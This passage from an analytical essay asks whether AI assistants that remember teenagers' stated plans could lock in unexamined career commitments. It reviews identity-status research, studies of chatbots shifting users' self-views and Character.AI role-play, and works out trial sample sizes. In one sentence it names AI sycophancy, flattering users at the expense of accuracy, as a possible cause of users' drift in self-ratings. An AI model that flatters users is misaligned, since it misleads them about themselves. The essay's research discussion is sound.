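Doubt in adolescence tended to persist. Each additional unit of average reconsideration about school was associated with 2.59 times the odds of later being in moratorium rather than achievement, and 1.93 times the odds of being in moratorium rather than closure. Participants whose reconsideration carried over more from one day to the next also had about twice the odds of ending up in moratorium compared with each of the other paths. Becht and colleagues suggest that these adolescents may have been stuck in exploration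 that undermined their commitments. This fits Bratman's view that constant reconsideration defeats planning, although some of them may have had a school that gave them good reason for doubt.

The closure group did reasonably well on these measures. They were less firmly committed than the achievers but much less uncertain than the people in moratorium. As adolescents, they differed from the achievers mainly in having thought less about their best friends. They had also thought less about school, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

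"Closure" in this study is looser than Marcia's foreclosure, because the researchers assigned people to it by how they handled their commitments between 18 and 24, without establishing whether they had ever considered alternatives. Many people were in different groups for different parts of life. For example, about 40% of those in closure about friendship were in achievement about education. The study tracked only identity, so it can't show whether people in closure were happier or more successful at 24.

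Another finding by Becht and colleagues is only weak evidence that openness would turn a foreclosed student into an achieved one. For most adolescents, a day of stronger commitment led to less reconsideration the next day. Those with a smaller drop in reconsideration were more likely to reach achievement than moratorium, and the researchers conclude that adolescents who were more flexible from day to day developed the strongest identities. However, the finding held only for friendship. The size of the drop also distinguished both committed groups, achievement and closure, from moratorium but not from each other.

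Prolonged doubt may also be emotionally harmful. *Linking Identity and Depressive Symptoms Across Adolescence* (2019) used samples of 497 and 1,022 adolescents to test whether identity uncertainty leads to depressive symptoms or depressive symptoms lead to identity uncertainty. Becht and colleagues report that adolescents whose reconsideration of their commitments increased had more depressive symptoms a year later, and that the reverse did not hold. The researchers compared each adolescent with their own usual level, so a gloomy temperament can't explain the result, though a family crisis that came before both changes might.

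Becht and colleagues cite earlier research by Luyckx and others in which exploration was associated with making commitments during adolescence, but increasingly with depressive symptoms in early adulthood. That study compared people of different ages at one point in time. If the pattern is real, there is more reason to help a 22-year-old keep a commitment than to help a 15-year-old do so.

### Whether exploration has to come first

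Marcia's scheme suggests that a young person should explore first and commit afterwards. Defenders of commitment can point to research in which the order was different.

In *Identity Structure and Processes in Adolescence*, Bogaerts, Claes and colleagues (2018) surveyed 530 students at a Flemish high school, with an average age of 15, three times at yearly intervals. They measured identity synthesis, a coherent sense of who one is, with statements such as "I know what kind of person I am". When students had a firmer sense of identity than was usual for them, they explored their existing commitments in more depth a year later. They also seemed to consider more alternatives, but this result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Exploration did not predict a firmer sense of identity the following year. The researchers conclude that people may need some self-knowledge before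 they can explore productively.

If so, an assistant that unsettled a 15-year-old's picture of herself to get her to explore might make her explore less. She could be more willing to try theatre if she felt sure of who she was, just as a child explores a playground more freely when a parent is nearby.

They also found that when students explored their existing commitments in more depth than usual, they considered more alternatives a year later, and identified more strongly with their commitments. An assistant that helps the student with the medical plan find out what doctors do all day might therefore make her more likely to look at other careers, even if it never mentions one.

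The results give less support to the stored declaration itself. Bogaerts and colleagues measured students' sense of who they are separately from their career commitments, and making commitments did not lead to a firmer sense of identity. A student could be quite sure that she is patient, sociable and good in a crisis without knowing what to do with her life, and that confidence might free her to explore. The effects were also modest, and 38% of the students had dropped out by the third survey.

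The order of doubt and commitment may depend on the area of life. *Identity uncertainty and commitment making across adolescence* (Becht, Nelemans and colleagues, 2017), the five-year Dutch study that Branje and colleagues describe, found that doubt came before stronger commitment in friendship but not in education. It appears to draw on the same 494 people as the 2021 study, so the two are not independent.

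The daily answers in the 2021 study suggest why. When adolescents doubted a friendship, they thought less about that friend the next day, but when they doubted their school, they thought slightly more about it. Becht and colleagues suggest that teenagers can change friends fairly easily but know they are unlikely to change schools, so they may look for something good about the one they have. The effect was among the weakest in the study. Still, it may mean that people use doubt to leave a commitment when they can and to accept it when they can't. A student who could still switch from sciences to drama might behave more like the teenagers who doubted a friend, even though her choice concerns education.

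### Exploration where alternatives are scarce

Some people object that the ideal of a long search before commitment belongs to a particular kind of society. *Identity in Emerging Adulthood* describes the search as beginning, in largely individualistic Western settings, when young people can imagine several possibilities and live where several are available. Branje and colleagues describe prolonged education and late entry into adult roles as features of contemporary Western society. The people in the studies above had these advantages. Schwartz and colleagues surveyed university students, and about 88% of the Dutch participants came from families of medium or high socioeconomic status. Advice to keep one's options open is easier to follow in such families than in a family that needs a second income next year.

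A Chinese survey gives this objection some support. In *Identity Statuses and Psychosocial Adjustment in Chinese Adolescents*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 4,666 final-year students at 79 high schools in Zhejiang province as they prepared for the national college entrance examination. They grouped the students by commitment, in-depth exploration and reconsideration. The foreclosed group had the best overall results for anxiety, well-being and resilience.

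Gao and colleagues suggest that foreclosure may suit the school system these students were in. Their education centres on one examination, which leaves little time for other interests, and it rewards those who get on with the work. Reconsidering what she wants from life could put a student at a disadvantage there, and an assistant that kept encouraging her to do so might be giving her poor advice. But Gao and colleagues do not take the result to mean that foreclosed students are more mature. They warn that commitment under such pressure may reflect compliance more than the student's own wishes.

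There are other reasons for caution. Foreclosed students in the Chinese sample did better than students who were uncertain, uninvolved or somewhere in the middle, but they could not be compared with students who had committed after a search, because no such achievement group emerged. The questionnaire may also favour committed students, because agreeing with one of its commitment statements, "My education gives me certainty in life", is already close to reporting low anxiety. Becht and colleagues used the same questionnaire for their participants from the age of 18.

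Some young people outside the West also explore their identities. Gao and colleagues note that researchers have found broadly similar sets of identity statuses in Japan and Turkey as well as in the Netherlands, Belgium and Hungary. They also describe a study of younger Chinese adolescents whose sense of identity became less coherent between the sixth and ninth grades, as they moved from accepting their parents' values towards forming their own. Young people in China evidently do question what they have inherited, but they may differ from their Western peers in how much room they have to act on their doubts and how much they risk by trying.

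### Whether a remark at 15 qualifies

Someone could accept all of Bratman's account and still doubt that it applies to a sentence a 15-year-old typed while asking for help with biology. The self-governing policies he describes are ones a person endorses on reflection, and they have authority because she still reasons from them. A stored sentence can outlast that endorsement. If she has quietly stopped thinking of herself as a future doctor, an assistant that reminds her of the plan is holding her to a commitment she no longer endorses rather than helping her govern herself.

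Bratman's defenders could answer that someone can have a real plan without having explored alternatives. A student who chose her mother's career without a second thought may still intend to be a doctor and organise her schoolwork around that goal. That seems right, and it gives an assistant a reason to help her carry out the plan. But her plan isn't a policy about which desires should count. She has never decided that she should discount interests like acting, so an assistant that did so for her would be making up a policy.

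The test that worked for Ann is also less useful here. Ann will be much the same person at the end of the evening, and she can predict what she'll regret. A student who goes to medical school will spend years among doctors, take on their interests and make friends there. At 30 she may be glad that she kept to her plan, but if she had gone to drama school, she might have been just as glad. Her satisfaction would then show that she had adapted to her choice, so predicting it at 17 wouldn't help her choose between the two.

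Good survey results have a similar weakness. A foreclosed student may be content for as long as her surroundings suit her commitment. Bogaerts and colleagues cite Marcia's suggestion that a sudden change of circumstances can throw foreclosed people into confusion, because they can no longer rely on familiar rules and situations. The Zhejiang students answered their questionnaires before they left school, and leaving may be when such a change begins. Bogaerts and colleagues also cite research by Waterman and others, who found that commitments went with greater well-being only when they matched a person's core sense of self. Branje and colleagues describe a study of over 1,000 adolescents in which identity did not predict whether they had a job or a partner five years later, but did predict how they felt about their work and relationships.

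To show that early commitments fit people later, researchers would have to follow foreclosed students until after their circumstances change and compare them with similar students who had explored alternatives. How many would still hold the same commitment by then is a separate question, since many young people change course without prompting.

By Bratman's own standard, the doubting student would sometimes be right to reopen her plan. Researchers associate foreclosure with a low tolerance for threatening information, which is a poor habit of reconsideration by that standard because it keeps out important news along with trivial distractions. When she finds at 17 that she loves acting, she learns something about herself that she couldn't have taken into account at 15. A great deal depends on what she does about it, and she still has some months before she has to apply.

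## The case that assistants loosen identity or widen exploration

Some recent research suggests that chatbots can move people away from what they have already said about themselves. In one experiment, people's self-descriptions drifted towards the chatbot's own character. In two studies of online communities, users described pretending to be someone else. The worry about foreclosure and the defence of commitment both assume instead that an assistant keeps people close to their earlier statements. If either drift or pretending is the main effect, two years with an assistant would be more likely to change the student's view of herself than to keep it the same.

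### Drifting towards the chatbot's character

The experiment comes from *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 110 adults in the United States and analysed data from the 92 who finished, whose average age was 39. Participants rated from 0 to 100% how well 20 traits, such as "cheerful", "organized" and "stingy", described them. They then chatted by text for 5 to 15 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, and rated themselves again.

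The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to discuss personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the other half to discuss non-personal topics, such as why cats are popular on the internet.

To measure the chatbot's character, the researchers had GPT-4o complete the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers. They then calculated how far each participant was from the model by adding up the differences on all 20 traits, ignoring whether each difference was positive or negative:

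D = |p₁ − m₁| + |p₂ − m₂| + … + |p₂₀ − m₂₀|

Here p is the participant's rating of a trait and m is the model's, each a number from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means identical ratings, and 20 would mean opposite extremes on every trait. The researchers used the same formula to compare participants with each other.

| Average distance | Before | After | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model, personal topics | 4.19 | 3.83 | 0.22 |
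| From the model, non-personal topics | 4.55 | 4.38 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Between participants, personal topics | 5.32 | 5.07 | 0.31 |

People who discussed personal topics ended up closer to the model than the other group did, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.026). Across both groups, the average movement was 0.25, or about half a standard deviation of the individual movements (d = 0.51). The shift was small in everyday terms, at less than 2 points per trait on the 100-point scale in the personal group, or about 8% of the original gap. Ratings also moved in other directions, by about 8 points per trait in total, and movement towards the model somewhat outweighed movement away from it.

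Longer conversations were correlated with more alignment (r = 0.25). This doesn't show that length caused the alignment, because participants could stop whenever they liked after five minutes. Those who aligned more also enjoyed the conversation more, and may have stayed longer for that reason.

Of the 46 people in the personal group, 33 said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. Swann and Hill's participants could reject a label because they had heard it, but participants in this study rarely had one to reject, since only 13 of 1,919 conversation turns mentioned any of the measured traits.

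Participants in the personal group also became about 5% more alike. The test treated 1,035 pairs drawn from only 46 people as separate observations, so it overstates how certain this result is. Li and colleagues modelled their study on earlier research in which two people in conversation came to see themselves more similarly. Friends may therefore have the same effect on each other, but millions of people may talk to the same chatbot.

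### Whether the chatbot's character was the cause

GPT-4o's answers described a very agreeable character, high on sincerity and trustworthiness and low on jealousy and stinginess, so moving towards it mostly meant thinking better of oneself. On average, participants lowered their ratings on all eight unflattering traits and raised them on eight of the twelve flattering ones. A pleasant chat could have caused these changes whatever the chatbot's personality, as could sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

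Four traits could help to separate these explanations, because participants initially rated themselves clearly above the model on them. Their ratings of these traits should have fallen if they were drifting towards the model, and risen if they were feeling better about themselves. The average ratings rose for "generous" and "organized" and fell for "affectionate" and "loyal", but none moved by more than 2 points, so the averages don't show which explanation is right.

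The topics are another possible cause. The personal list invited people to discuss an accomplishment they were proud of, what they were grateful for and their most treasured memory. Writing about these things in a diary might also have improved their opinion of themselves. The researchers randomised the topic but gave everyone the same chatbot, and no group wrote alone or talked to a person. They acknowledge they didn't vary the model's personality, and that participants may have been matching a general idea of what AI is like.

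Li and colleagues also note that they measured change only once, right after a single conversation. They regard the change as a short-term shift, much as Swann would, and leave open whether it lasts or builds up. They think minors may be especially susceptible because their self-concepts are less stable, but the youngest participants in the study were 21.

Even a lasting shift of this kind might not change a commitment. The questionnaire covered traits, not plans, values or abilities. A student who comes to think of herself as more enthusiastic and outgoing can still see herself as a science person and plan to become a doctor. The extra confidence might lead her to try an audition or help her through a medical school interview.

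A chatbot could also pull people towards a stereotype. *AI vs. Identity* (Northwestern University, 2026) describes research by Elizabeth Gerber and her colleagues, who had AI write college application essays for different kinds of student. The essays for trans students often told a story of trauma and overcoming prejudice, a theme missing from those for young women who fitted conventional expectations of gender and sexuality. The researchers did not test whether students came to see themselves as the essays described them.

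Gerber compares the danger to the one facing a medical student whose parents pushed him into medicine and told him to forget about music or politics. Her comparison shows why a person can loosen an old identity without exploring others. If a student who planned to study medicine gave up her plan because an assistant had given her a different account of herself, she would have changed direction without considering alternatives, and Marcia and Archer would still call her foreclosed.

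### Trying out selves on Character.AI

The evidence that chatbots widen exploration comes mainly from Character.AI, where people chat with AI characters that they or other users have created. Users can also write a persona for themselves and speak as that person. For *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) observed the platform's official community on Discord, a messaging service, for eight months and analysed 4,172 posts in which users introduced themselves. Half of these users gave their age as 13 to 17. Of the 2,110 who said they were under 18, 59% had made at least one character.

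The researchers grouped 148 other posts by users under 18 into themes to learn what young people did with the characters. Some users had made copies of themselves, including one 15-year-old's "myself with glass super powers". Others based characters on people they knew, such as an annoying younger sister or a group of false friends. A 17-year-old recreated middle school to relive it, and another user made a "closeted transgender therapist".

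Blake and colleagues sort these activities by purpose into "restoration" (seeking comfort), "exploration" (creative experiments and testing limits), and "transformation" (rehearsing identities and working through difficult experiences). Their "transformation" is closest to what identity researchers mean by exploration.

The young users seldom described a long relationship with one companion. They moved between characters as their moods and favourite shows changed. One participant's favourite was a character from the series *Murder Drones* in November 2024 and one from a different franchise by February 2025. If an assistant had saved the first answer, that record would have been out of date by February.

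Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, studied a much larger set of posts from the Character.AI community on Reddit. Three researchers coded a sample of 400 by hand and developed themes. They then used an AI model to apply the themes to 22,374 posts from October 2022 to March 2025. They did not report the users' ages, so their findings may describe adults as much as adolescents.

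About 5% of the posts were about users playing a persona, either a version of themselves or something quite different. One user played a dragon on some days, a ghost on others, and sometimes a human delinquent. Another was already questioning their gender and tried out he/him pronouns with the chatbots. The user said it felt "amazing" and credited Character.AI with helping them realise they were trans.

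That user's account is the best example in either study of a chatbot helping someone explore an identity. The user had a doubt, tried an alternative in private and learned something from how it felt. Ma and colleagues call the platform a "socio-emotional sandbox", where people can try out roles without performing for everyone they know. Some users chose false names because they would be mortified if anyone found their chats. A student whose parents introduce her as the doctor in the family might value the same privacy, because she could spend an evening as a drama student without having to explain herself to them.

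### When role-play counts as exploration

Neither study shows how often this happens. The Discord users were unusually keen, and the researchers could not verify their ages. The researchers also saw only what users chose to post, not what they did in their chats. The Reddit percentages are of posts, not people. Someone who tried on an identity and learned nothing from it would also have little reason to write about it.

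Many of the creative examples from Discord grew out of an interest the young person already had. A 14-year-old who loved theatre created a troupe of travelling actors, and a 16-year-old who liked writing stories favoured a role-play about a mysterious door. This may be exploration in depth, but it doesn't show that chatbots lead people to interests they would not otherwise have considered. Similarly, the student with the medical plan might spend her evenings playing a surgeon, using a lot of imagination to rehearse the role she had already chosen.

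Role-play may also have little to do with the user's own identity. A lesbian user quoted by Ma and colleagues sometimes played romances with male characters and said that she was not her character and was having fun. Marcia and Archer's interviewers would want evidence that the play had led the person to investigate options or change how they lived.

An alternative is also easier to try with a chatbot partly because it is less realistic. Character.AI users can edit or delete a reply they don't like and generate another. Ma and colleagues describe these users as directors as well as performers. A student playing a young actor could remove every bad audition, whereas a real youth theatre would show her whether she still liked acting after a poor performance and a long rehearsal. The same controls would let someone who wanted confirmation keep only the replies that agreed with her.

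However, chatbots often failed to portray users as they wished. Characters misgendered them, lost track of the plot or turned a family story into a romance. One user specified that a character was shorter than they were, but the character still towered over them. The chatbots often failed to retain what users had declared, which is the opposite of the problem with a stored commitment. Young users on Discord asked for better memory, mainly to keep characters and stories consistent. Better memory might make the characters more convincing, but it might also make users' own personas harder to leave behind.

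Character.AI is therefore a poor guide to what a commitment-tracking assistant would do. The same student could pretend to be an actor there in the evening and tell her homework assistant the next morning that she plans to become a doctor. Blake and colleagues also report that the company barred users under 18 from open-ended chats with characters from 25 November 2025, so the behaviour they recorded predates that change.

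### What research on social media adds

There is more research on social media, where young people have also tried out identities. Avci, Baams and Kretschmer (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Social Media Use and Adolescent Identity Development*, reviewed 32 studies of 19,658 adolescents with an average age of about 16. They found that what adolescents did on social media mattered more than how long they spent there. Those who actively edited their profiles, posted or blogged, for example, tended to explore their identities more.

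The result fits the view that chatbots can widen exploration, since making a character is more active than scrolling. But only four studies support the finding about posting and editing, and three were qualitative, including one with 11 participants and one with 16. The fourth surveyed 712 young people in Italy and Chile and found positive associations in six of eight tests. Only two studies examined the link between time spent and exploration, and their results conflicted.

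Most of the studies measured everything at one point in time, so a correlation between posting and exploring could mean that posting prompts young people to explore, or that those who are already exploring have more to post about. A third factor, such as moving to a new school, could also lead to both. A survey of chatbot users would have the same problem. If students who role-played as actors were more open to careers in theatre, the openness might have come first.

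The review also contains some support for the worry that identity becomes fixed. In three qualitative studies, feedback on social media reinforced adolescents' self-concepts; in one of these, the feedback was the number of likes on their posts. A longitudinal study of 218 American students found no such link. Avci and colleagues suggest that an adolescent interested in science who watches chemistry videos is both exploring and reinforcing that identity. It would be just as hard to tell which the student is doing when she asks an assistant about medical school.

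The review by Avci and colleagues left out studies of professional and gender identity, so it doesn't cover a choice between medicine and theatre or the Reddit user's experiment with pronouns. It also left out services built purely for messaging, such as WhatsApp, even though messaging is more like a conversation with a chatbot than posting on a public profile is. Only four of the 32 studies examined commitment, so it remains unclear whether exploring on social media leads young people to commit to anything.

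### Findings that would separate the views

None of this research rules out the worry about stored commitments, because the effects could occur together. Suppose the student talks to a chatbot about drama school on Tuesday evening. If she filled in a questionnaire that night, she might rate herself as more outgoing than she had that morning. On Thursday she asks her usual assistant what to do with her summer, and it suggests a hospital placement because she once said she was going to be a doctor. Li and colleagues' experiment could detect only a short-term loosening like Tuesday's, not the influence of a stored statement, because it ended straight after one conversation with a chatbot that had no earlier record of the participant.

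A longer experiment could look for both. Researchers could give students assistants with different personalities, switch memory on for a random half of each group, and follow everyone for several months. The three views predict different results.

| What researchers would measure | Assistants fix identity | Assistants pull users towards their own character | Assistants give users room to explore |
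|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between users of the same assistant | They persist, with each user staying close to their own early statements | They shrink | They persist or grow, as users try different things |
| Effect of the assistant's personality | Little | Users of a reserved assistant come to see themselves as more reserved | Little |
| Effect of memory on students who have begun to doubt | They look into fewer alternatives | None in particular | They look into at least as many |

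Researchers would need to measure traits and commitments separately. Otherwise they might see students become more cheerful and conclude that the students' identities were flexible, even if none of them had reconsidered a career plan.

Role-play needs its own test. Researchers could take students who are committed to one career but have begun to wonder about another, and randomly assign them to role-play one or the other. Over the next few months, they would record whether the students investigated the second career, such as by visiting a class or talking to someone in the job. If those who had role-played the second career investigated it more, role-play would have widened their exploration. A third group that did no role-play would show whether rehearsing the chosen career had made students less likely to look elsewhere.

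## How often early commitments change without any assistant

An assistant can prevent only those changes in commitment that would otherwise have happened. If nine in ten foreclosed teenagers would stay foreclosed whatever software they used, an assistant that remembered their declarations could hold back at most the remaining one in ten. If most would have moved on within a few years, it could hold back many more, but it would have to counteract whatever was already leading them to change. For decades before assistants had persistent memory, psychologists measured how often these commitments change, so their figures show what happens without such an assistant.

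### Movement between statuses in adolescence

*Identity status change during adolescence and young adulthood* (Kroger, Martinussen and Marcia, 2010) provides the broadest figures, pooling 124 studies from 1966 to 2005. In studies that followed the same people over time, an average of 36% moved to a more mature identity status, 15% moved to a less mature one and 49% stayed where they were. In studies that compared people of different ages, the share in moratorium rose steadily up to age 19 and then fell, while the share in achievement grew through late adolescence and young adulthood. Foreclosure and diffusion became less common during high school and fluctuated after that. Many young adults had still not reached achievement.

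At 17, the student with the medical plan is therefore approaching the age at which moratorium is most common. But the 36% is not the chance that she will reopen her plan, partly because of what researchers count as progress. In *Change Within Stability*, Larsson, Carlsson and colleagues (2026) follow earlier studies in ranking the statuses from diffusion through foreclosure and moratorium to achievement, and they count any move up as progress. A boy with no plans who takes up his father's trade without considering alternatives has therefore progressed from diffusion to foreclosure. If a woman who chose medicine after a long search now has doubts, her move from achievement to moratorium counts as regression.

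An assistant could therefore increase both the rate of progress and the number of teenagers in foreclosure. If it encouraged aimless teenagers to declare a career and kept reminding them of it, more of them would move from diffusion to foreclosure.

The 36% also covers people who began in any of the four statuses. Someone already in achievement can't progress, and someone in diffusion can progress to any of the other three. The rate for people who began in foreclosure could therefore be higher or lower than 36%.

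In *On the progression and stability of adolescent identity formation*, Meeus, van de Schoot and colleagues (2010) surveyed 923 younger and 390 older adolescents five times, covering the ages from 12 to 20, and found that 63% kept the same identity status throughout. This is more stability than in the meta-analysis, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different sets of statuses. Meeus and colleagues split foreclosure into "early closure" and "closure", and moratorium into an ordinary and a "searching" form.

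Of the seven transitions that accounted for the movement towards maturity, four led from the two forms of moratorium to either closure or achievement, and two led out of diffusion. Only one led out of a foreclosed status, from early closure straight to achievement. None led out of closure, so *The Identity Status Continuum Revisited*, a review of this research, treats closure and achievement as relative endpoints of adolescent development. Many young people settle into closure after a period of doubt, so doubt at 17 doesn't reliably end in achievement even without an assistant.

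The direct route from early closure to achievement is puzzling, because in Marcia's scheme people have to explore before reaching achievement. Some of these adolescents may have had a few months of doubt between two surveys. In *Identity formation in adolescence*, Klimstra, Hale and colleagues (2010) warn that researchers who measure once a year can easily miss a crisis this short.

Klimstra and colleagues appear to have analysed the same two groups of 923 and 390 adolescents as Meeus and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They tracked commitment, exploration in depth and reconsideration separately instead of sorting people into statuses. Average commitment hardly changed between ages 12 and 20. Older adolescents explored their commitments in more depth, and boys reconsidered theirs less as they grew up. Adolescents who reconsidered more than their peers in one year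 also tended to do so in later years, and this consistency was no weaker in early than in late adolescence. The researchers conclude that adolescents change how they deal with their commitments more than the commitments themselves.

These studies measure how committed students are, rather than which career they plan to pursue. A student who switched from medicine to theatre would keep the same score if she was as sure about theatre as she had been about medicine. Students could therefore change course often even though average scores move little.

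Boys reconsidered their commitments slightly more at around 16 to 18, when Dutch students move from school to university, and then less again. Klimstra and colleagues regard this as a sensible response to a new place and new people. Girls reconsidered less than boys throughout, without a similar rise, which the researchers could not fully explain. They suggest that the girls may already have had more mature identities and so felt less need to adapt. If assistants do suppress doubt, there would be the most doubt to suppress during transitions like this one, at least for boys.

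In *Educational identity statuses*, a smaller study of the same stage of life, Christiaens and colleagues (2023) questioned 204 Dutch adolescents twice, a year apart, starting at an average age of 17.7. Most had a coherent educational identity, while a sizable minority were in what they call an identity crisis. Most stayed in the same status, and among those who changed, more moved from crisis to coherence than the other way.

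Daily diaries show more change than yearly surveys. Branje and colleagues describe a study that collected daily reports in 15 separate weeks over five years. About half of the adolescents had fairly strong and stable commitments throughout, while the other half became less committed for a time in middle adolescence. We can't tell from the recovery in the strength of their commitment whether they returned to their old commitments or found new ones.

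For the half with a dip, an assistant's reply on a bad day could matter. In the daily answers that Becht and colleagues analysed, commitment to school reduced the next day's doubt, and doubt reduced the next day's commitment. If an assistant restored a student's confidence in her plan on Monday, she might doubt it less on Tuesday, and her commitment might then be less likely to weaken further. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot's reminder has this effect, or whether the effect would last beyond the week.

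### Firm and developmental foreclosure

The effect of an assistant would also depend on the kind of foreclosure. In 1995, Jane Kroger distinguished "firm" from "developmental" foreclosure. People in firm foreclosure hold on to their commitments and remain closed to alternatives. In developmental foreclosure, the unexamined commitment is a temporary stage, and people are open to exploring alternatives when new experiences give them reason to.

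An assistant would matter mainly for what Kroger calls developmental foreclosure, where the young person would otherwise go on to explore alternatives. Suppose two 15-year-olds both say that they are going to be doctors. One would have ignored theatre at 17 without any reminder of medicine, so an assistant that reminds her changes little. The other would have joined a youth theatre and started asking actors about their work. If the assistant's replies lead her to give up on theatre instead, she will look like the first student to anyone who interviews her at 19. The worry is that an assistant could make developmental foreclosure look firm in this way.

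The two students are hard to tell apart in advance. At 15, both are committed and neither has explored, so Marcia's two criteria put them in the same category. An interviewer could ask how they would react if something better came along, but a student who has never encountered a serious alternative may not know. The difference becomes clear only once one of them has changed her commitment, and by then an assistant may have affected whether she did.

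A study of adults gives a rough idea of how many people stay in foreclosure and how many leave it. Larsson and colleagues used Marcia's interview to ask 105 people in Gothenburg, Sweden, about work, romantic relationships, parenthood and the balance between work and family at about ages 25, 29, 33 and 39. Of the 34 participants in foreclosure at 25, 15 (44%) were still in foreclosure at every later interview. The other 19 were in a different status at least once.

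These proportions probably overstate firm foreclosure among teenagers. By 25, some people with developmental foreclosure will already have left it, so those still foreclosed are a more settled group than foreclosed 17-year-olds.

### Leaving foreclosure between 25 and 39

Committed people in the Gothenburg study mostly stayed committed. The largest group, 37 of the 105 participants, had the same status at all four interviews, either foreclosure or achievement. The share in achievement grew from 43% at age 25 to 61% at 39, while moratorium fell from 14% to 3% and diffusion disappeared. Foreclosure stayed at about a third of the sample, although some people left it and others entered it.

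The counts by Larsson and colleagues also show how many people left foreclosure between one interview and the next. The yearly rates below are approximate and miss anyone who left and came back between interviews.

| Ages | In foreclosure at the start | In another status at the next interview | Approximate rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 29 | 34 | 12 (35%) | 1 in 10 |
| 29 to 33 | 41 | 17 (41%) | 1 in 8 |
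| 33 to 39 | 36 | 7 (19%) | 1 in 25 |

From age 29 onwards, moves between foreclosure and achievement were significantly rarer than they would have been if a person's earlier status had no bearing on their later one. Some foreclosed people may still have reached achievement after 29. By 33, 57% of the whole sample were in achievement, so if earlier status made no difference, about 23 of the 41 people in foreclosure at 29 would have been among them.

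The published totals don't show exactly how many people moved from foreclosure to achievement, but they do set limits on the number. Between ages 29 and 33, 22 people entered achievement. At most 11 of them could have come from moratorium and diffusion, so at least 11 came from foreclosure. The upper limit is 17, because only 17 people left foreclosure. So between 27% and 41% of the foreclosed participants reached achievement within about four years, in a period when the move was "rarer than chance". From ages 33 to 39, the same reasoning gives five to seven people out of 36, when chance would predict about 22.

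### Whether there is a window that closes

The yearly rate at which people left foreclosure was at least as high between 29 and 33 as in their late twenties, so it doesn't support a cutoff at about 29 for reconsidering an unexamined commitment. If there is a window, it seems to narrow in the mid-thirties.

One explanation is that the participants' circumstances changed. Between ages 25 and 39, the share who were students fell from 43% to 3%, and the share who had children or were expecting them rose from 8% to 82%. Larsson and colleagues suggest that being a partner, parent or employee may leave little room for extensive exploration. They also note that a new career can seem less attainable at this age if it requires years of further education. A 36-year-old accountant with two children may be as curious about theatre as she was at 26, but acting on that curiosity would now be far harder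 on her family.

Better measurement could also explain part of the fall. A second researcher scored a sample of the interviews and agreed with the first on 85% of participants at ages 25 and 29, and on 95% at 33 and 39. If an interviewer wrongly scores a foreclosed person as achieved at one interview and scores them correctly at the next, the data will show a change that never happened. These false changes would have been more common in the earlier years. The sample is also small, and the last row of the table includes only seven people.

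Adults' identities are more stable in some areas of life than in others. Maehler (2022), in *Determinants of ethnic identity development*, followed adults' ethnic identity through four stages, from unexamined to achieved. Only a third stayed in the same stage, and most moved forward or backward. Disruptive life events did not explain who changed. These results count against the idea that adults lose the capacity to re-examine who they are, but they don't show that careers are equally easy to reconsider, since a person can rethink her ethnic identity without retraining.

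People can also change their commitments without changing status. In the Gothenburg study, a few of the participants who kept the same status throughout had changed their commitments entirely between 33 and 39. The interviewers gave them the same status because they had explored about as much as before. Others kept both their status and their commitment but came to see the commitment differently. At 33, a participant called Markus described his career as a series of coincidences. At 39, he ran his own company in the same industry and explained how well the work suited his spatial ability and his liking for numbers.

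For a 17-year-old who plans to study medicine, practical deadlines probably matter more than any psychological window. She may still be able to reconsider at 30, but doing so before she applies would spare her years of training for a job she doesn't want. An assistant that delayed her doubts by two years could therefore do some harm even if it never prevented them. A researcher who interviewed her only at 25 might find her in identity achievement and conclude that the assistant had made no difference.

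### How large a trial would have to be

These base rates make a modest effect hard to detect. Suppose researchers gave young people an assistant and switched its memory on for a random half of them. If 36% progressed without memory, as in the meta-analysis, and 30% progressed with it, the memory would be holding back one in six of the people who would otherwise have progressed.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

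n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share who progress without memory and p₂ the share who progress with it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size if it exists. With these figures:

n = 7.84 × (0.36 × 0.64 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.06² ≈ 960

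The trial would need about 960 people in each group, or 1,920 altogether. Even the 1,313 adolescents studied by Meeus and colleagues would be too few. The number depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Share who progress with memory (36% without) | Movers held back | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1 in 12 | 3,930 |
| 30% | 1 in 6 | 960 |
| 24% | 1 in 3 | 225 |
| 18% | 1 in 2 | 92 |

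A trial with 100 people in each group would therefore be likely to detect an assistant that held back half of the movers, but would usually miss one that held back a sixth. Finding no effect wouldn't show that assistants are harmless. A fall of six percentage points would still mean that 6,000 of every 100,000 young people didn't progress when they otherwise would have.

To finish with 1,920 participants, a trial would have to start with about 3,100 if it lost 38% of them, as the study by Bogaerts and colleagues did. If it also admitted only young people in foreclosure, who made up about 15% of the Flemish sample described by Verschueren and colleagues, the researchers would have to screen about 20,600 people to find those 3,100.

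A short trial would also make an effect harder to detect, because fewer people would move during it. The 36% comes from studies that followed people for various lengths of time. If only 10% of foreclosed participants moved in a year, as in the first row of the Gothenburg table, an assistant that kept one in six of those people from moving would reduce this to 8.3%. Researchers would need about 4,700 people per group to detect that difference.

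A trial would need fewer participants if it mainly enrolled people who were likely to move out of foreclosure. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the foreclosed participants are in firm foreclosure and would stay there regardless. Among the other half, 60% would move if their assistant had no memory and 50% would move if it did. A trial that enrolled both kinds would have to detect a drop from 30% to 25%, which would take about 1,250 people per group. If it could enrol only the second kind, it would need about 385 per group.

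Nobody can reliably identify developmental foreclosure in advance, but researchers could look for students who have recently begun to doubt a plan they never examined. They could also record whether these students look into an alternative within three months, instead of waiting for their identity status to change. More students are likely to look into an alternative than to change status, and researchers would be less likely to miss a doubt that came and went between two interviews.

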